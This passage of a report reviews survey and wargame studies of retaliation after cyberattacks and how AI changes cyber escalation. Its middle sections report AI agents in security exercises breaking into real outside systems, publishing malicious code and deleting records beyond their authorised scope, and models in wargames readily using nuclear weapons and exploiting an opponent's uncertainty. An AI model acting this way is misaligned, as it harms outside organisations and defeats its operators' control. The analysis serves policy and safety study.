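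In another experiment, 2,025 Americans chose between pairs of scenarios. In an example from Georgia Tech's *Grappling With Uncertainty Amid Cyberattacks* (2024), intelligence attributes one attack to China with 70% certainty and another to Britain with 40% certainty. Support for retaliation fell as certainty fell, but the effect depended on the respondent's party and on the suspect, according to *Cyberattacks and public opinion*. Respondents gave allies the benefit of the doubt more often than rivals. Uncertainty may therefore reduce public support for retaliation least in a crisis with a country like China, where restraint would matter most.

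### Retaliation in kind

Retaliation can range from sanctions to bombing. Leal and Musgrave (2023), in *Hitting back or holding back in cyberspace*, used a conjoint experiment to find out which responses Americans would want. The experiment randomly combined the features of invented attacks to estimate how much each feature mattered. Respondents generally preferred to answer a cyberattack with a cyberattack. They were willing to go further when an attack caused more economic damage or more casualties, and they wanted harsher retaliation against state agencies and terrorist groups than against individuals or civilian hackers.

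The preference for replying in kind fits the idea of a firebreak. Support for retaliation also rose steadily with the damage, which fits the idea that people judge attacks by their effects. The World's *Ladder theory part II* (2022) quotes Leal and Musgrave as saying that "there is no bright line" between severe and less severe attacks, which also counts against a threshold at the first death.

Leal and Musgrave's results seem to contradict those of Hedgecock and Sukin, who found that the scale of an attack hardly mattered. The two results may be consistent if people want some retaliation after almost any attack, but want harsher retaliation when the damage is greater.

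In the Atlantic Council's *What Do We Know About Cyber Escalation?* (2019), Benjamin Jensen and Brandon Valeriano studied how people behave when they can use cyber operations themselves. YouGov surveyed 1,000 adults in each of three countries: the United States, Russia and Israel. Respondents proposed a strategy for a crisis between Green and Purple, two invented nuclear powers with a territorial dispute and a history of recent crises. Versions of the scenario differed in whether the crisis began with a cyber incident and whether respondents could choose a cyber response.

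Jensen and Valeriano conclude that cyber operations offer an "offramp" from escalation. They report that even respondents with more aggressive attitudes tended to avoid military force when they could harm the opponent through cyberspace. This supports the idea that people see cyber operations as different in kind from bombing. It is weaker evidence that cyber operations calm a crisis, because some people would probably choose any non-violent option over force if it were added to the list. Fischerkeller's objection that such choices don't show how an opponent would react also applies here.

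### Cadets and deniable attacks

In *Implausible Deniability and Escalation in the Gray Zone*, Sukin and Hedgecock (2026) surveyed 735 cadets at the US Military Academy at West Point, nearly all of whom will become army officers. Each cadet read about an attack in Somalia that killed or wounded four US soldiers and eight civilians. The attack was either armed or cyber, and the attacker was the Iranian army, insurgents sponsored by Iran, or insurgents with no named sponsor. Sukin and Hedgecock studied deniability, which differs from doubt because a state can deny an attack that everyone knows it carried out.

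In the main result, 40.7% of cadets chose a response that counted as escalation after a cyberattack, compared with 5.0% after an armed attack. This looks like the opposite of a firebreak, but much of the difference comes from how escalation was defined. An armed strike on insurgents counted as escalation if they had launched a cyberattack, but as proportional if they had launched an armed attack. When the Iranian army made an armed attack, none of the listed responses counted as escalation.

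Sukin and Hedgecock acknowledge that the list favours their result and show that the cadets did not choose at random. That doesn't fully solve the problem, because a cadet who wanted the same armed strike in every version would not be choosing at random either.

A more informative measure is the share of cadets who wanted any armed response, which was about a third after a cyberattack. In Sukin and Hedgecock's regressions, the share was about 27 percentage points higher after an armed attack, or roughly 60%. This gap is larger than the one Kreps and Schneider found, and it comes from a group that is generally more hawkish than civilians. Sukin and Hedgecock still say that the preference for replying in kind falls short of a true firebreak, because so many cadets were willing to answer a cyberattack with armed force.

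The cadets also held back under another form of deniability, when Iran attacked through insurgents it sponsored. Only 7% then wanted an armed strike on Iran, compared with 27% when the Iranian army attacked. Doubt about Iran's role doesn't explain this well, because 71% of the cadets given the insurgent scenario thought the ties to Iran were strong. In their written answers, many cadets wanted to punish the attacker without starting a larger conflict, and one feared that "a physical attack might escalate the conflict too much". The Lonergans likewise expect deniability to give a victim room for restraint.

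### When a survey and a wargame disagree

People may not do in a crisis what they support in a survey. In *Evidence of the unthinkable*, Reddie and Goldblum (2023) used both a wargame and a survey experiment to test whether countries use nuclear weapons more readily if they have specialised ones, with a small explosion or an electromagnetic pulse, as well as the usual large ones. Their question did not cover cyber operations.

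In the survey, 208 people advised a leader through three scenarios: a rival's new military base, a cyberattack by an unknown attacker, and a nuclear threat. The results imply that about 33% of participants who had only large nuclear weapons recommended nuclear use, compared with 64% of those who also had specialised ones.

In the wargame, SIGNAL, three players competed online for territory and resources, and two of them had nuclear weapons. Over 425 games, the specialised weapons raised the odds of nuclear use by 2%, which is indistinguishable from no effect. The margin of error is wide, but it excludes an effect as large as the survey's.

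The survey made it easy to recommend nuclear use. Respondents could choose as many options as they liked, and those with specialised weapons had more nuclear options to choose from. When Reddie and Goldblum counted only respondents who ranked nuclear use first, the effect of having specialised weapons was smaller and no longer statistically significant. In SIGNAL, by contrast, a player had to spend resources to prepare an attack and could be attacked in return.

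The wargame isn't necessarily more accurate than the survey, because people playing for points may be much too willing to use nuclear weapons. Players used them in about 73% of SIGNAL games, while only 9% of teams did so in the second scenario of the International Crisis Wargame. SIGNAL also had a known last round, in which nobody could retaliate. When Reddie and Goldblum left that round out, the odds of nuclear use were 24% higher with the specialised weapons, although this too could be due to chance.

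For cyberattacks, a gap in stated support might shrink once people have to act and bear the consequences, or it could grow if the prospect of a counterattack made them more cautious. US officials in the Naval War College games also held back after cyberattacks, which gives some reassurance.

### How much public opinion matters

The public does not decide whether to go to war, and a government could launch airstrikes before anyone had run a poll. Public opinion probably matters more for a long campaign than for a first strike. Shandler and colleagues say scholars now agree that it has at least a measurable effect on decisions about sustained military operations. Kreps and Schneider argue that it also matters for threats, because an opponent may doubt a threat that the public would not support. The cadets are closer to military decisions than the public is, but as junior officers they would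 not decide whether to strike Iran.

A harder problem is that respondents only imagine the deaths. A real attack would bring funerals, weeks of news coverage and politicians demanding a response, none of which a paragraph or a short video can reproduce. Surveys about real incidents avoid this problem, but those incidents have been much milder. One was the SolarWinds hack, which compromised US government agencies through a software update. In a survey reported in The National Interest's *American Public Reticent to Retaliate Against SolarWinds Hack*, half of the women supported sanctions, 27% a cyberattack and 13% a physical response. Only 48% of Americans said they had seen at least some news about the hack, so this restraint may partly reflect a lack of interest. None of these surveys show whether people would judge an attack run by AI differently.

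Most respondents were American, and nationality can matter more than anything the researchers varied. In Shandler and colleagues' experiment, Israelis who saw the deadly cyberattack scored 3.98 for retaliation and Britons scored 2.55, a difference several times larger than the effect of the weapon or the deaths. Jensen and Valeriano's survey included Russians, but none of these experiments included people in China, even though the crisis Fischerkeller fears most is one with China.

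## What changes when cyber operations use AI

Most players and respondents in these studies judged cyber operations that people plan and run. AI could change how quickly a state can find and exploit a weakness, how closely people control an operation once it starts, and who advises leaders in a crisis. Researchers have tested AI advice directly by putting language models (the kind of AI behind ChatGPT) in the role of leaders or their advisers. The effects of changes in speed and human control have to be inferred from studies of ordinary cyber operations.

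### Faster exploits

In April 2026 the AI company Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a language model unusually good at hacking, and gave it only to selected organisations so they could secure their software. *Mythos and the Evolving Cyber Landscape*, by the AI policy think tank IAPS, called for urgent action on what IAPS saw as a national security risk. Sceptics replied that Anthropic was exaggerating. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored similarly on several tests, and no catastrophe had followed its launch.

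*Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), a review of the public evidence by the research group Epoch AI, combines about 15 benchmarks, most of which measure how well a model builds exploits. Mythos Preview scored about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a likely range of 3 to 13 months. Some of the tests on which GPT-5.5 had matched it were too easy to separate the two models.

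The evidence on finding vulnerabilities is less clear. The number of serious vulnerabilities recorded by 21 notable organisations in May 2026 was 262% above their 2025 baseline. But Anthropic had offered up to $100 million of free use of its model, so the rise may partly reflect people searching harder. The maintainers of curl, which is heavily audited software, got one minor vulnerability and four false alarms from the model.

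States already use AI in intrusions. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes a group that used the company's coding tool against about thirty targets and got into a few. Anthropic believes with high confidence that the Chinese state sponsored the group. DiMolfetta (2026) reports in *AI hacking tool used in US aerospace sector intrusion, Google says* that Google described Chinese and North Korean hackers using AI to analyse stolen information, pose as recruiters and spread through networks.

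If exploits become quick to make, two of the Lonergans' reasons for restraint weaken. Leaders will more often have a cyberattack ready when a crisis comes. They will also lose less by using it, since a state has little reason to save an exploit it can soon replace.

AI matters less for the most dangerous targets, because an attacker still has to get inside the network. *Cyber Operations and Nuclear Stability* (Schneider, 2026) argues that nuclear command centres are very hard to reach. The attacker would need physical access to cables on the opponent's soil, or would have to intercept encrypted radio and satellite links from within line of sight. It isn't obvious that a language model would help much with either. A state that attacks through a network it was spying on also still risks losing that source of intelligence, however easy the exploit was to develop.

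Defenders have the same tools. Epoch AI expects that if such models became widely available, organisations would have to patch their software much faster. Faster patching would make exploits less reliable, which favours restraint. But it would also make exploits stop working sooner, which gives leaders a reason to use them quickly.

The best explanation for the calm after NotPetya is that the losses were financial, and AI does less to change that. Faster exploits make an attack deadlier only if they let attackers into more of the systems that keep people alive.

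AI could increase doubt about who launched an attack. Townsend (2026) reports in *AI Is Giving Lesser-Resourced Attackers Nation-State-Level Reach, Google Warns* that criminals as well as states are automating their attacks. A government that would once have suspected a few rivals may have to consider criminal groups too. Hedgecock and Sukin found that such doubt lowers public support for retaliation, although it also makes it easier to blame the wrong country.

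Overconfidence is a bigger worry, since only teams with an exploit used nuclear weapons in the International Crisis Wargame. In an interview with Texas National Security Review, *The Balance of Control and Vulnerability*, Schneider suggests that developers are building AI in a way that encourages confidence in its answers, and that an attacker could create "misplaced certainty" by manipulating the data. She presents this as a topic for her next paper, so it is not yet a finding.

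The confidence might be justified. Epoch AI notes that Mythos Preview raises fewer false alarms than earlier models, partly because it can check a weakness by building an exploit for it. But accurate advice would not remove the danger, since the exploit in the wargame was also good.

### Intrusions that nobody ordered

An AI agent is a language model that carries out a long series of steps on a computer by itself. In November 2026, Google said that Russian-speaking hackers had used one to run the first fully automated AI cyberattack (Otto, 2026, *Google says Russian-speaking hackers ran the first fully automated AI cyberattack*). These agents are fast but leave conspicuous traces. In December, the FBI warned that hackers were using agents against governments and critical infrastructure (The Hacker News, 2026, *FBI Warns Hackers Are Using Autonomous AI to Attack Government*).

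An AI agent can attack something its operator never chose when nobody supervises each step. In September 2026 Anthropic published an assessment of four such incidents. Its Claude models were doing security exercises and had been told they had no internet access. A configuration mistake had left them connected, and they broke into the real systems of outside organisations. In the most serious case, Claude Mythos 5 published malicious code in a public software repository. Fifteen systems installed it, and the model then entered a security company's database. In another, Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company with the same name as the fictional target and deleted records.

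Anthropic found that the models had tended to dismiss evidence that the systems were real and had pursued the task recklessly. It found no attempt to hide anything and no goal beyond the exercise. The company thinks this behaviour is unlikely in ordinary use, where nobody has told the model to carry out a cyberattack. That reasoning does not cover military agents, which would have such instructions. Two newer models still took harmful actions in about 30% of simulated repeats of the worst case, compared with about 80% for Mythos 5.

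Isolating agents from the internet would have prevented these four incidents, but not all such cases. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) mentions a separate test in which Britain's AI Security Institute deliberately gave Mythos 5 internet access, and the model also took unauthorised actions.

Suppose a military's AI agent stole a rival's data and deleted its records by mistake during a crisis. To the rival, the damage would look the same as that from a deliberate attack. Buchanan and Cunningham worried that a defender can't tell spying from preparation for an attack. Here the rival would also have to work out whether anyone had chosen the target. If the other government said the AI had made a mistake, the rival would have little reason to believe it, because a government that had ordered the attack would say the same thing.

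The attacking government might not know that it carried out the attack either. One of the four incidents happened in January 2026, and Anthropic found it only in August. A government that had not yet discovered such an incident could deny in good faith an attack it had carried out.

Even after finding the first three, Anthropic had trouble interpreting them. In July it said the models appeared to believe they were in a simulation. By September it had concluded that it should not have relied so heavily on what the models said they believed. Anthropic needed weeks to reach that view even though it had the transcripts, so a rival government could hardly do it during a crisis.

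Transcripts of an AI system's actions are better evidence than governments usually have after an accident. Anthropic agreed to give METR, an independent evaluator, wide access to its records. A government could give a rival similar access, though few militaries would want to hand over the logs of a hacking tool.

### What drones suggest about machines without crews

*Wargame of Drones* (Lin-Greenberg 2022) tested whether people respond differently to the loss of a drone than to the loss of a crewed aircraft. In seven games, 28 people with military experience planned the US response after a fictional country shot down an American reconnaissance aircraft. All three teams that lost a plane and its crew of four recommended military strikes, while none of the four teams that lost a drone did. If the type of aircraft made no difference, there would be a 1 in 35 chance that the three teams recommending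 strikes were the three that lost a crew.

Two real incidents show the same contrast. Turkey shot down a Russian drone in October 2015, and Russia publicly ignored it. When Turkey shot down a crewed Russian jet the next month, Russia bombed Turkish-backed rebels.

By analogy, a state is unlikely to go to war because a victim has destroyed its AI hacking agents or the servers they run on. But human hackers already work at a safe distance, so replacing them with AI changes less than replacing pilots with drones did. The wargame also provides little evidence about how people respond to an attack carried out by a machine. An attack that killed four soldiers might well provoke the same anger whether a drone or a pilot carried it out.

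Drones also have a drawback. Boston University's *The Remote Revolution* reports Lin-Greenberg's argument that they make leaders more willing to start confrontations, so confrontations become more frequent but generally less intense. If AI agents have the same effect, most of the extra intrusions may be harmless, but more of them would be under way when a serious crisis began, with more chances for one of them to go wrong.

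### Language models in place of leaders

*Human vs. Machine* (Lamparth, Corso, Schneider and colleagues, 2024) compared 214 national security experts, in 48 teams, with three language models. The players advised the US president in a crisis with China near Taiwan. In the second half, a US AI-enabled weapon misfired and killed members of China's maritime militia. The human teams responded differently depending on whether China wanted to escalate. Because the players represented the side that caused the accident, the game can't show how Chinese leaders would react to it.

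The models simulated whole teams playing the same game. Of 21 possible actions, GPT-3.5 chose 16 about as often as people did, GPT-4 chose ten and GPT-4o chose nine. The models were not uniformly more aggressive than people. In the first half, all three had a stronger preference than people for holding fire unless fired upon, but GPT-4 and GPT-4o also favoured using the AI weapon for automated targeting more than people did. The simulated discussions had a "farcical harmony", and describing the players as pacifists or aggressive sociopaths made no significant difference.

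Those models are now old, as are the five in a 2024 study by Rivera and others, which began some of its games with a cyberattack. According to *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models* (2025), models ran eight countries in each simulation, choosing from 27 actions over 14 days. All the models escalated at first, in no predictable pattern. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) reports that Xu and others found similar results in 12 newer models in 2025.

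In *AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026), GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played the leaders of rival nuclear powers in 21 games. Claude used tactical nuclear weapons in 86% of its games, Gemini in 79% and GPT-5.2 in 64%. A model deliberately chose all-out nuclear war only once. No model chose any of the eight concessions among the 30 options. GPT-5.2 used tactical nuclear weapons in 17% of its games without a deadline and in all of its games with one.

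Payne's simulation also included accidents, occasionally replacing a player's action with a more aggressive one. Only that player knew the action was accidental, and the models sometimes tried to exploit the opponent's uncertainty. In one game, GPT-5.2 wrote that its accident might make the opponent think it was willing to escalate unpredictably. Of these experiments, this one comes closest to simulating an intrusion that nobody ordered, but it shows how models react rather than how governments would.

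These rates are much higher than those of the human teams in the International Crisis Wargame. Some of the difference is probably due to the game, because each of Payne's games had a winner. People who played SIGNAL for points also used nuclear weapons readily.

*The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) got a very different result by asking single multiple-choice questions. It asked eight models to advise real states in 76 escalation scenarios. Every model recommended nuclear use in under 2% of its answers, but nuclear threats in 8% to 22%. Both studies tested GPT-5.2. Their percentages aren't comparable, because one is a share of answers and the other a share of games, but the contrast is a reason to doubt that a model's restraint on a single question will last through a long contest against an opponent.

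Jensen and colleagues asked each question five times, with the options in a different order each time. A model gave the same answer all five times on only 43% of the escalation prompts. It switched between a nuclear option (threat or use) and a non-nuclear one on 24%. Models also chose a nuclear option more often when advising North Korea (31% of answers) than when advising the United States (10%), which may partly reflect real differences in strategy.

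An official who asks a model only once would not see this inconsistency. In the wargames, doubt tended to make people more careful, so advice that sounds more certain than it is could remove a source of restraint. Neither Payne nor Jensen and colleagues tested this, because no human leader in their studies made a decision after receiving a model's advice. Seven of the nine nuclear-armed states have said that humans will keep control of decisions about nuclear use, so models are more likely to influence those decisions through advice than to make them.

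Some governments may still want automation to make their threats more believable. Payne cites experiments by Michael Horowitz and others suggesting that automated nuclear threats may be more credible because humans have less control over them. Some teams in the International Crisis Wargame planned automatic retaliation for similar reasons, with the same risk of an accidental launch.

### Centralised networks and false data

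Schneider argues in a 2026 article that the danger of a cyberattack on nuclear forces depends heavily on the shape of their networks. The internet has so many small parts, and so many routes between them, that it can lose many parts and keep working. A network that runs through a few large hubs is easier to control, but losing a few hubs can bring it down. The danger also depends on whether nuclear and conventional forces share satellites, data centres and communication links. Schneider expects each design to have a different main risk.

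| | A few large hubs | Many small parts and routes |
|---|---|---|
| Shared with conventional forces | Inadvertent nuclear use | Accidental nuclear use |
| Separate from conventional forces | Deliberate nuclear use | Most resilient, but costly and inefficient |

With a few separate hubs, an attacker can be fairly sure what it is hitting and that the damage will spread, which makes a first strike more tempting. If conventional forces also use the hubs, an attacker may hit one during a conventional war and lead the victim to think its nuclear forces are the target.

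Command hubs would be the most dangerous targets, but also the hardest to attack. Schneider thinks an attacker would more likely put false data into a warning or command system, so that its operators no longer know what to trust. In the interview, she recalls that as a young officer in South Korea, she watched a screen for signs of a North Korean attack. A more experienced colleague knew which sensors tended to malfunction at that time of day, so they could ignore one reading and trust the rest. She says that with today's sensors, she would have to believe all of the data or none of it.

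AI can combine data from many sensors, discard errors and keep a warning system working when some of the sensors fail. It also adds weaknesses, because the processing takes place in a few hubs and operators who don't understand the algorithm may not know which of its results to doubt.

Schneider's argument is mostly theory, and some of the evidence she cites weakens it. In wargames and Cold War false alarms, people were if anything too cautious about treating a warning as real, which makes it less likely that false data would lead to a nuclear launch. Her article treats inadvertent and accidental use as the more likely dangers, but in the interview she says that wars have mostly begun with deliberate escalation and that certainty now worries her more than uncertainty. A further inference is that AI could connect her worries about accidents and certainty if it turned false data into a confident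 warning, because an officer may find it harder to doubt a system that has already checked thousands of readings.

Other scholars worry about speed. According to Payne's summary, Johnson argued in 2023 that AI could undermine nuclear deterrence because it leaves leaders less time to decide and because machine reasoning is hard to follow. This would reduce the breathing room that the Lonergans credit for past restraint. For most cyberattacks this seems avoidable, since a government doesn't have to respond as fast as an agent can attack, and waiting a week to respond to the loss of some data does little harm. But leaders warned of incoming missiles may have only minutes.
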